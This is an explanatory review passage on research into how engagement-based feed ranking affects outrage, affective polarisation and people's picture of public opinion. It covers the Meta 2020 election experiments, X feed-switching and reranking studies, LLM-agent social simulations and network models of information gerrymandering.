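In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether approval from other users leads people to express more moral outrage. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained an outrage classifier on 26,000 tweets from public controversies, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The rest, a less political group, had tweeted about a passenger being dragged off a United Airlines plane.

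When a user's outraged tweets drew twice as many likes and shares as usual, she expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day she tweeted. This estimate controls for how much she tweeted, how many followers she had, and how much feedback her other tweets received. The effect is small, since someone who writes a hundred outraged tweets a year would write only two or three more, even if the extra likes and shares continued all year. Brady and colleagues argue that the effect could add up across a network, and that it could be larger for politicians, whose feedback can far more than double. Users with a long history on Twitter responded less to recent feedback, perhaps because they had mostly adjusted years earlier.

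People also copy those around them. Users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own ideology would predict, and likes had less influence on whether they expressed it. Two experiments in a simulated Twitter environment, with a total of 240 participants, supported these observational results. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) reports similar results for posting in general. In four large datasets, people's posting followed the same patterns as animals learning to obtain rewards, and in an experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how soon people posted again.

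These studies measured likes and shares, which depend only partly on the ranking algorithm. It is plausible that ranking influences what people write, because a post that more people see can collect more likes, and Twitter's algorithm gave extra exposure to angry tweets. But none of these studies varied the ranking and then tracked the same writers over the following years.

Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* comes closer to a causal test on real platforms. A browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. Those users then wrote posts that were less toxic. They also spent less time on the three platforms, saw fewer advertisements and moved some of their use elsewhere, which helps explain why a company might leave toxic posts in place. The experiment changed what people read rather than how much approval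 their own posts got, so it is more direct evidence that users copy what they read than that they learn from rewards.

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that engagement ranking acts as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, shows people who post which messages spread, and gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. The article is a commentary, so it offers a way to think about the problem rather than a measurement.

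Some contributors don't shift to the subjects that draw the most engagement. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, examined more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets on divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and impeachment drew much more engagement than tweets on the economy or health care. The candidates still wrote mostly about the economy and health care, as voters wanted, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. One reason is that each further tweet on a divisive subject drew less engagement than the one before. Candidates also have to answer to voters, unlike people who post anonymously.

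The finding is about the subjects candidates choose, not their tone, and a candidate can write angrily about health care. It also does not rule out a selection effect. Posts could become angrier overall without any writer changing style if angry writers gain followers while calm ones get discouraged and stop posting.

### Why experiments on readers miss the second loop

Suppose that 30% of the political posts on a platform would be angry if no feed had ever ranked by engagement. After years of ranking, writers have adapted, and 40% are angry. The engagement-based feed favours angry posts, so they make up 50% of the political posts its users see. Researchers move a few thousand randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for two months. In that feed, 40% of the political posts are angry, so the measured difference is 10 percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 20 points, but the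 experiment leaves out the 10 points that come from writers adapting, because their angrier posts appear in both feeds.

Running the experiment for longer would not fix this, because writers respond to their whole audience, and a few thousand readers out of many millions make no difference to what succeeds. To detect the loop, researchers would have to change the ranking for an entire platform, or for a community that mostly reads its own members, and then track what people write. Such changes are rare, and when a company makes one, other things usually change at the same time.

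Clementson uses this gap to explain how persuasion experiments can give mixed results even as the supply of information gets worse. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the supply has got worse. A small effect on readers is equally consistent with a damaged supply and a healthy one, and only evidence about writers can show which exists.

### The ranking or the network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) challenge the central role that both loops give to the ranking. They built a small social network with 500 users, each played by a language model. Each user had a written persona based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. Each user's feed held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five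 widely reposted ones from other accounts.

On average over five runs, about 92% of the network's links among Democrats and Republicans joined members of the same party. The most-followed tenth of users held 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies. A chronological feed greatly reduced the inequality, cutting the most popular user's following from about 203 to 56. But it did not reduce the split between the parties, and it strengthened the link between extremity and influence. They suggest that extreme posts stand out more when no algorithm filters the rest. Ranking posts by signs of empathy and reasoning weakened the link between extremity and influence and raised cross-party ties from about 8% to 13%, but it also concentrated attention slightly more.

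They blame the way such networks grow. People repost what provokes them, others find and follow new accounts through those reposts, and these accounts supply the next round of posts. On this view, the trouble can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". Their basic model doesn't quite support that wording, because half of its feed is popular posts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The chronological version is better evidence, because the parties stayed apart there too.

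How much that result means depends on the personas given to the simulated users. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, reran the same kind of simulation and changed only the personas. They removed statements such as "You are a strong Democrat", lists of people and groups the user loves or hates, and the user's 2020 vote, but kept the user's ideology, main political concerns and demographics. With the full personas, almost no ties formed across party lines. Without the partisan details, the share of cross-party ties rose towards 21.5%, the share in a study of American legislators on Twitter.

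The models were already too partisan before they interacted. With full personas, their feeling-thermometer gap was 15 points wider than among the people they represented, and all the models playing Democrats described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean. Michailidis and colleagues suspect that a language model treats every line of its persona as an instruction, whereas a survey respondent may state a party preference and then not think about politics for a week. They don't recommend any version of the personas as correct, because none matched all the real-world figures.

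This weakens what seemed to be the strongest part of the 2025 result. If the personas make users almost never follow opponents, no feed could bring the parties together, and the chronological feed's failure to do so is weak evidence about real people. The finding about inequality looks more reliable, because the concentration of attention on popular accounts depends less on users' party.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) give similar reasons for caution in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They had language models play a game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. Changing only the format of a persona, not its content, shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. The researchers would accept lightly tested simulations as a source of hypotheses, but want much stronger checks before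 anyone uses one to explain polarisation or choose a policy.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) take roughly that approach in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They tested ways of getting 13,835 simulated users to engage with reliable news, as a first screening before trials with people. Adding news posts to the feed raised engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study of humans. Moving two news posts from random positions to the first and third places raised that engagement about sevenfold. If people responded the same way, ranking would have a very large effect even with the network unchanged, but the human study did not test position. The simulated users also take in all 40 posts at once, whereas people stop scrolling partway through a feed.

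Experiments with real users suggest that ranking itself has an effect. Around the 2024 presidential election, Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a more diverse feed (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research). According to Northwestern University (2026), the engagement-based feed amplified outrage and political content compared with the other two. Because assignment was random, the three groups' networks were alike on average at the start, so differences between them can't explain the result.

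The effects of the ranking and the network are hard to separate any further in the X experiment, because the ranking helped to build the network. A user who switches to a chronological feed after years of recommendations still follows accounts she found through the algorithm, so the old ranking continues to affect what she sees. A cleaner test would give new users different feeds from their first day, before they have built their networks.

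## Whether feed ranking increases political polarisation

Engagement-based ranking shows people more angry political posts than a chronological feed does, and readers think slightly worse of the other side just after seeing the posts it selects. That reaction could fade within the hour or build up over years. To find out which, researchers have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users for between one week and three months, then asked those users how they felt about the other party.

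### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The largest tests took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of their feeds, and outside academics designed the experiments with Meta's researchers. The academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, as Iyer (2023) recounts in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

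In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left the others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The volunteers were heavy users. Those who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more than average, or about a fifth less time than the first group.

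The chronological feed also changed what people saw. The table shows relative changes, based on figures from the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. In absolute terms, uncivil posts on Facebook fell from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%.

| Type of content | Average share, Facebook | Change on Facebook | Average share, Instagram | Change on Instagram |
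|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the chronological feed had fewer insults but more material from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues still found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

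*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. The experiment tested the echo-chamber theory, which holds that people grow more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of each user and of every friend, page and group they were connected to. For a random half of the users, all posts from sources with the same leaning were then ranked lower in the feed, including non-political posts.

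The treatment cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. On a typical day, a user in the control group saw 143 such posts out of 267, and a user in the treated group saw 92 out of 255. Posts from sources on the other side replaced only part of the reduction, rising from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, while posts from sources with no clear leaning rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. Treated users also reacted more often to each like-minded post they still saw.

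None of the eight attitudes that Nyhan and colleagues chose in advance changed measurably. Seven estimates were 0.03 standard deviations or less, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the eight. For affective polarisation, the experiment was large enough to detect a shift of about 0.02. The researchers also looked for groups that responded differently, by ideology, political knowledge, age and years on Facebook, and found none.

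In a third experiment, Guess and other members of the team removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. This cut the political news they saw by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by about 31%. Polarisation again did not change, but these users knew less about the news. Guess told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so reshares leave people better informed on balance.

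### Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed its ranking while these experiments were running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company introduced 63 "break-glass" changes around the election, many of them temporary measures to make false claims of voter fraud less visible. The control group in the 2023 study by Guess and colleagues therefore used a version of the algorithm designed to show less misinformation than usual. The study's paper did not report these changes.

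Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to count views of news articles from more than a thousand outlets. After the election, the untrustworthy share of these views fell by about 24%. They argue that the emergency changes could explain much of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed, in which the algorithm's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower. (This is the same gap as the 68.8% in the table, measured from the other end.)

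Undoing the measured 24% drop in the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy sources would take a rise of about 32%. By a rough calculation, that would leave the share 22% below the chronological feed's, instead of 41%. This probably overstates the correction, because the drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two study periods don't match exactly.

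Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their comparison remains fair for the autumn of 2020, because users were assigned to feeds at random. But it can't show how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month. If the ordinary ranking is more divisive than the emergency version, replacing it might reduce polarisation more. The critics did not reanalyse the attitude surveys, so this remains only a possibility. Outsiders still don't know the exact dates and effects of most of the 63 changes.

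### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues avoided relying on a platform by paying X users to change their own settings. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the experiment between July and September 2023. At the start, 76% used the default algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Some people had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

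Turning on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Among people who began with the chronological feed, those who switched ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

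Turning the algorithm off changed none of these opinions, although that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the part that turned it on. Neither switch changed affective polarisation. On an index combining affective polarisation with party identification, the estimated effect was −0.004 standard deviations for turning the algorithm on and 0.002 for turning it off.

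The accounts people follow may explain why only switching to the algorithm had an effect. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27% of posts, compared with 21%) and far fewer by news organisations (11%, compared with 27%). People new to the algorithm began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these people went back to the chronological feed, they would see 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never left it.

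Long-standing users of the algorithm were presumably already following such accounts and kept following them after the switch, which would also explain why the chronological feed did not change attitudes on Facebook.

The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than the evidence for the shift in opinion. The researchers could see the followed accounts of only about 280 people in each of the two relevant groups. The share who followed any conservative account was 3.7 percentage points higher among those who had switched, a difference of about ten people. No one in the experiment turned the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, which would have tested the explanation directly. People who seek out the chronological setting are also older, more educated and more interested in hard news than those who accept the default. The results held after correcting for such differences, but Gauthier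 and colleagues can't exclude unmeasured ones, such as a stronger wish for control.

A whole population can shift to the right together without becoming more polarised. Here, though, the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. That would widen the distance between the parties on issues without making their supporters like each other any less, but the sample was too small to test for this pattern reliably.

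### Removing and adding hostile posts

Swapping one whole feed for another changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, instead changed only the posts they suspected of doing the damage. (The journal *Science* published the work in November 2025 under the title *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.)

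They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, before that year's presidential election, and 1,256 of them finished. Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. After three days of observation, the extension changed the feeds of the treated groups for a week:

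- In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so that treated users saw 91% fewer of them than the control group.
- In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the user's own politics, so that treated users saw 23% more.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts rated them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Short surveys inside the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness of about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these had disappeared by the final survey.

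The two treatments had nearly equal effects, even though the extension demoted an average of 85 hostile posts per user per day in the first experiment and added only 11 in the second. Perhaps a few posts near the top of a feed matter more than many further down, or perhaps the similarity is due to chance, since both intervals are wide and come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people stayed or how often they liked and reposted, though a larger trial might detect a small change.

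### Two degrees and the national trend

To put an effect of two degrees out of 100 in context, researchers often compare it with the long-run rise in partisan dislike. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculate in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* that Americans rated their own party 27.4 points above the other in 1978 and 56.3 points above it in 2020. The gap grew because ratings of the other party fell by 6.2 points a decade, or about 0.6 a year. At that rate, 2.11 degrees equals about three and a half years of change and 2.48 degrees about four. Piccardi and colleagues give slightly lower figures of 3 and 3.6 years.

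Comparing the effect to three years of change gives a fair sense of its size, but it doesn't mean that a week without hostile posts reversed those three years. The trend reflects a lasting change, whereas the experiment measured feelings one day after the treatment, and nobody knows how warm those people felt a month later. The effect also can't keep accumulating at the same rate, because at 2 degrees a week people would pass the end of the thermometer scale within a year.

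The estimate used in this comparison is also uncertain. Converted into years, the interval for the first experiment runs from about three months to six and a half years. The experiment admitted only people whose X feeds were at least 5% political, so the participants were not typical of X users or of Americans generally. The long-run surveys also measure attitudes toward parties, while the experiment measured attitudes toward their supporters. Finally, a treatment can reduce partisan dislike without removing its cause, so the result doesn't show what caused the dislike.

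### Why the results differ

According to the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, all three Facebook experiments found effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is about 27 degrees, as it was for the gap between the parties in 1978, these effects are smaller than one degree. The best estimates from X are therefore two or three times as large as any effect found on Facebook, although the low end of their range is also consistent with the Facebook results.

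The experiments' results probably differ mainly because the treatments removed different amounts of hostility. The echo-chamber experiment reduced uncivil posts by only 1.24 a day, because there were few to begin with. In the median Facebook user's feed, 6.9% of the content was political. Among the X users in the reranking experiment, 32% of posts were political and about a tenth of the whole feed was hostile, or roughly 17 of 158 posts a day. The extension removed nine-tenths of those, about 15 a day. The two experiments defined uncivil and hostile posts differently, but not differently enough to explain such a gap.

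The same reasoning may explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation on X. Milli and colleagues found that X's chronological feed still contains plenty of hostility, so switching between it and the ranked feed changes users' exposure to hostility only a little, whereas the extension nearly eliminated it. The positive result therefore shows that a ranking could make people dislike their opponents more, or that a better one could help. It doesn't show that X's own ranking increases this dislike compared with a chronological feed.

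Another possible reason is that most participants had used these platforms for years, and a few weeks of a different feed may not reverse the effects of earlier ones. Nyhan and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that for ethical reasons they only reduced like-minded content, when increasing it might have had a larger effect. But there is some evidence against the past-exposure explanation. People who had recently joined Facebook responded no differently from long-time users, and X users moved in both directions, so they had not reached a ceiling.

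Critics of the Facebook studies often say that three months is too short. It may be too short for slow changes to appear, but that can't be the whole explanation for the smaller effect, because the experiment that found the larger one lasted only a week. An effect may also appear quickly and then fade as people get used to a new feed, or be masked by the influence of widely watched election coverage on television. A three-month reranking experiment would help to separate these possibilities.

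A final difficulty applies to every one of these experiments. They changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends kept the old ranking. As Iyer notes, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Suppose a change in a person's own feed moves her feelings by b, and she also picks up a fraction c of any change in her friends' feelings. An experiment on scattered individuals measures roughly b, because her friends don't change. If the platform changed everyone's feed, each person's shift would pass to her friends and partly back again, and the total would be

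b + cb + c²b + … = b / (1 − c).

If b is 0.02 standard deviations and c is 0.5, the full effect is 0.04 standard deviations, which is still tiny. If c is 0.9, the full effect is 0.2. None of the experiments measured c. Writers who adapt to the ranking would also add to the total.

To allow for all of this, including the short duration and the modest change in content, the Integrity Institute analysis offers a rough guess that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the Facebook experiments would detect. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, over half of the US rise since 1978. The multiplier is a judgement, but it shows that the Facebook results rule out much less than the headlines suggested. However, the analysis also cites evidence from outside the experiments as reason to doubt that social media made a large contribution.

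### Other causes of polarisation

Partisan dislike in the United States was rising for decades before Facebook existed. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared American demographic groups and found that polarisation between 1996 and 2012 grew most among those least likely to use the internet and social media, such as the elderly. If feeds were the main cause of polarisation, the young should have polarised fastest. *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* similarly reports that Donald Trump beat the earlier Republican trend mostly among groups who were less active online.

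The first of these comparisons ends in 2012, when engagement-based feeds were still fairly new. Neither can detect indirect effects, such as those on a retired viewer who has never opened X but hears politicians and television hosts who spend hours on it.

Comparing countries provides another test, because the internet spread through all of them. Boxell and colleagues assembled 149 surveys from 12 wealthy democracies over about four decades. Affective polarisation rose fastest in the United States, at 5.6 points a decade. It rose more slowly in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. Countries where online news use grew more did not polarise faster. The trends matched other changes better, especially growing distance between the parties' politicians and a growing non-white share of the population. The number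 of 24-hour news channels also rose with polarisation.

The evidence is less favourable to social media if the comparison starts in 2000, because polarisation rose after that in every country except Britain and Germany. Some of these trends are based on only a handful of surveys, and 12 countries are too few to separate causes that changed at the same time. Politicians may also have moved further apart partly because of what feeds reward. Still, anyone who argues that ranking is the main cause has to explain why trends differed so much between countries with the same platforms.

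Reviews of the wider literature reach more negative conclusions about digital media. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) found that most causal studies link digital media to more polarisation in established democracies. But many of these studies examine the effect of using the internet or social media at all, rather than the effect of how a platform ranks its posts. They also measure polarisation in different ways. In one experiment, people who left Facebook for a month in 2018 scored lower on an index of political polarisation, but the index included how often they had seen news that helped them understand each party, and neither of its two measures of affective polarisation changed significantly. Showing people opposing views increased polarisation in an experiment on Twitter but reduced it in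 one on Facebook.

Knowing what caused polarisation in the past would not settle what a change in ranking can do now. *The Structural Turn in Polarization Research* (2026) cites a formal model in which economic stress drives people apart and they stay apart after the economy recovers. This is hysteresis, a change that does not reverse when its cause returns to the level at which the change began. Most of the large experiments worked by switching something off. If partisan dislike shows hysteresis, switching off an algorithm could leave it unchanged even where the algorithm had helped create it.

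## How feeds distort people's picture of what others think

A feed can weaken a collective decision by giving people a false idea of what everyone else thinks, even if it changes no one's opinion. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 voters want a flood wall and 40 don't. A supporter who believes she is in the minority may keep quiet at the public meeting. If half the supporters do this, 30 people speak in favour and 40 against, which makes the wall look unpopular and gives the remaining supporters a reason to keep quiet too. Other voters may stay at home because they think the result is certain. An opponent who would accept a lower, cheaper wall won't suggest one if she expects the other side to refuse.

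Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people who hold the majority opinion wrongly believe they are in the minority. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* gives a foreign policy example in which Americans mostly preferred to act together with other countries, but many thought that most of their fellow citizens wanted to act alone. Such mistakes have consequences because, as *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* points out, people often act on their idea of what the majority thinks, even when that idea is wrong.

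### Posting habits and ranking

In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), a published lecture, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues that social media misleads people about public opinion because a small set of extreme users dominates the discussion. These users may post more often, and ranking algorithms may also show each of their posts to more people, because hostile posts tend to draw the replies that the algorithms reward.

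Suppose that 100 of a platform's 1,000 users hold extreme views. Each of them posts ten times a week, and each of the other 900 posts once. The extreme users then write 1,000 of the 1,900 posts, or 53%. If the ranking also shows each of their posts twice as often as anyone else's, their posts fill 2,000 of every 2,900 places in people's feeds, or 69%. The table shows their share of what people see with and without each of the two causes, frequent posting and ranking.

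| | Everyone posts equally often | Extreme users post ten times as often |
|---|---|---|
| No boost from the ranking | 10% | 53% |
| Ranking doubles their exposure | 18% | 69% |

Extreme users make up a larger share of what people see mostly because of posting habits, which raise that share by 43 percentage points. The ranking adds another 16, and a chronological feed would remove only those 16. To bring the share back down to 10%, the ranking would have to show each extreme user's posts a tenth as often as other people's.

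The ranking's smaller contribution can still matter if people act on a threshold. Suppose a voter gains 10 points if she offers a compromise and the other side accepts, and loses 5 if it refuses. The offer is worth making if the chance of acceptance is above about 33%. If she assumes that her feed is representative and that extreme users always refuse, she puts that chance at 47% without the ranking's boost and 31% with it, when the true figure is 90%. These numbers are invented, and real voters have other sources of information, such as their neighbours.

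### Who writes about politics

In an interview reported in the Sustainable Media Center's *The Funhouse Mirror*, Van Bavel said that about 10% of American accounts produce 97% of political posts, a figure he often cites. The same numbers appear in Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019), which analysed 1.1 million tweets by 2,427 American adults over the year around the 2018 midterm elections. The median user in the study never tweeted about national politics.

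By these figures, the average member of the vocal tenth wrote about 290 times as many political tweets as the average other user, so the ten-to-one ratio in the example above is conservative. With posting this uneven, ranking can do little to make the other users less visible. Doubling the exposure of the vocal tenth would raise their share of the political tweets people see from 97% to 98.5%. Ranking has more effect on which members of that tenth people see.

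Not all of the vocal tenth are extremists, though the interview describes them as the people at the extremes. Slashdot's *Just 6% of US Adults On Twitter Account For 73% of Political Tweets* reports Pew's figures on the most prolific political tweeters. Of this 6%, 55% called themselves very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28% of users who didn't tweet about politics, so nearly half of the most prolific group chose neither label. The data come from one platform in 2018 and 2019, leave out politicians and news outlets, and count any tweet that mentions a member of Congress as political, even a birthday greeting.

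More recent surveys show a similar pattern. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two waves of the American National Election Studies to compare how often people post about politics with how they feel about the parties. On both Facebook and X, people whose feeling-thermometer ratings of the two parties were further apart posted more. Between 2020 and 2024, political posting fell among all groups, but the relationship between posting and this gap in ratings became steeper, especially on X.

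The same surveys show how far a platform's posts can drift from its users. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posting on Twitter exceeded Republican voters' by about 45 percentage points. By 2024 Republicans had a small lead, although the site's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. Anyone who judged the country by what people posted there would have seen a swing of about 50 points. The national popular vote moved by about six. (The 50 points are a rough estimate, because Törnberg had to convert answers such as "multiple times per day" into numbers of posts.)

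### Mistaking a few loud people for many

People seem to notice how much hostility there is online but not how few people produce it. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked 295 Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess was 38%, about 13 times the real figure of roughly 3%. Participants also guessed that these accounts wrote 38% of all comments on Reddit, toxic or not, close to the true figure of 33%.

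*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) tracked 929,000 accounts that had posted toxic comments. These accounts posted more than 14 million toxic comments, about 15 each, out of 559 million comments in total. Even for these accounts, only about one comment in forty was toxic.

The size of the misperception depends heavily on how "severely toxic" is defined. A comment counted as severely toxic only if software predicted that nine in ten people would see it that way. If the threshold is lowered to five in ten, the share of accounts that posted at least one such comment rises to 33%, and the public's overestimate, averaged over three surveys, shrinks from 38 points to 8. But confusion about the definition doesn't seem to explain the error. In a second survey by Lee and colleagues, 185 people saw a mixture of comments and were good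 at picking out the ones the software had labelled as toxic. Yet all but eight still overestimated the share of accounts that post such comments.

Feeds may not be the main cause of the error either. People who spent more time on Reddit or social media in general were no more or less accurate, though a survey of 295 people could miss a weak correlation. Lee and colleagues mention other possible causes, including news coverage of online abuse and a general tendency to overestimate the size of small groups.

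People often make similar mistakes on other subjects. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many of their compatriots hold pro-climate views and overestimated how many are sceptics. The errors ranged from at least 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

How far partisans overestimate the other side's extremism is harder to measure because their answers are unstable. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues repeatedly surveyed a panel of 9,810 people for *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (2024) and found that misperceptions of the other party varied by 16 to 23 points between surveys. Some apparently firm false beliefs may be guesses that people come up with when surveyed.

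### Information gerrymandering

The pattern of who hears from whom can mislead people enough to change a vote, even if everyone posts equally often and no software ranks anything. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game. Two parties of 12 players each had four minutes, during which players could change how they intended to vote. A party won if it got more than 60% of the final vote, which required at least three opponents to cross over. Members of the winning party earned 2 units each and the losers 0.5. If neither party reached the threshold, everyone got nothing, so losing was better than deadlock.

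Players couldn't see the overall count. Each saw a running poll of a few other players chosen by the researchers. In the balanced version, everyone's poll included three players from each party.

Here is one way to rig the polls, using yellow and purple parties and keeping six players in each poll:

- All 12 yellow players see four yellows and two purples.
- Six of the purple players also see four yellows and two purples.
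- The other six purple players see only purples.

Every player still appears in exactly six polls, so nobody has more influence than anyone else. But at the start, 18 of the 24 players see a poll in which yellow is winning with 67%. The six purples among them have a reason to switch, since a small payoff is better than none. Half of purple's total influence goes to six of its own members, who already agree with it. Politicians gerrymander electoral maps in the same way, by packing their opponents' voters into a few districts.

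Stewart and colleagues measure the imbalance by giving each player a score, which is the share of her poll that comes from the party it favours, made negative if that party is not her own. In the example, yellow players average 0.67 and purple players 0.17. The difference, 0.5, is the "influence gap", and it is the same as in the experiment's gerrymandered games.

The researchers recruited 2,520 people online. They also ran some games with "zealot bots", programs that always voted for their own party.

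| Who sees whom | Average vote share of the favoured party | Games that avoided deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | Neither favoured | 55% |
| Polls gerrymandered for one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to help one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side | Neither favoured | 15% |
| Bots placed to help both parties equally | Neither favoured | 0% |

Gerrymandering gave one party an advantage, but the result in the fourth row is more worrying for collective decisions. A disadvantaged party can close the gap only by having its own members hear more from each other. Once both parties do this, neither gains, most games end in deadlock, and the average payoff per player falls from about 0.69 units to 0.19. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each party acts sensibly given the other's behaviour, but both end up worse off.

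The percentages in the last column are imprecise because most conditions had only about 20 games. The game also differs from a national election, where published polls give everyone roughly the same picture and most voters earn nothing by joining the winners. It is closer to a legislature or a committee that needs a supermajority and whose members lose something if they fail to agree.

Stewart and colleagues found influence gaps of a similar size outside the laboratory, in records of which legislators sponsor bills together and in online political discussion before American elections. The gap favoured Republicans among political blogs in 2004 and on Twitter in 2010, but Democrats in people's news reading in 2016. These gaps can arise unplanned, and a recommender system that suggests whom to follow could accidentally widen or narrow them. The measurements don't show that any gap changed a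 real vote.

### When a well-connected group looks bigger

Palermo, Loreto and Cimini (2026), in *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd*, removed even the parties' incentives and asked only what people in a network would believe about its make-up. In their model, each person belongs to one of two groups and forms an impression of the whole population by averaging the impressions of her contacts, who have done the same with theirs. Nobody lies or reasons badly. After many rounds, the average impression settles at

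μ = (k₁N₁ − k₂N₂) / (k₁N₁ + k₂N₂ + 4pN₁N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the group sizes, k₁ and k₂ are the average numbers of ties members have within their own group, and p sets how common ties between the groups are. The result ranges from −1 (everyone seems to belong to group 2) to 1 (everyone seems to belong to group 1), and 0 means an even split.

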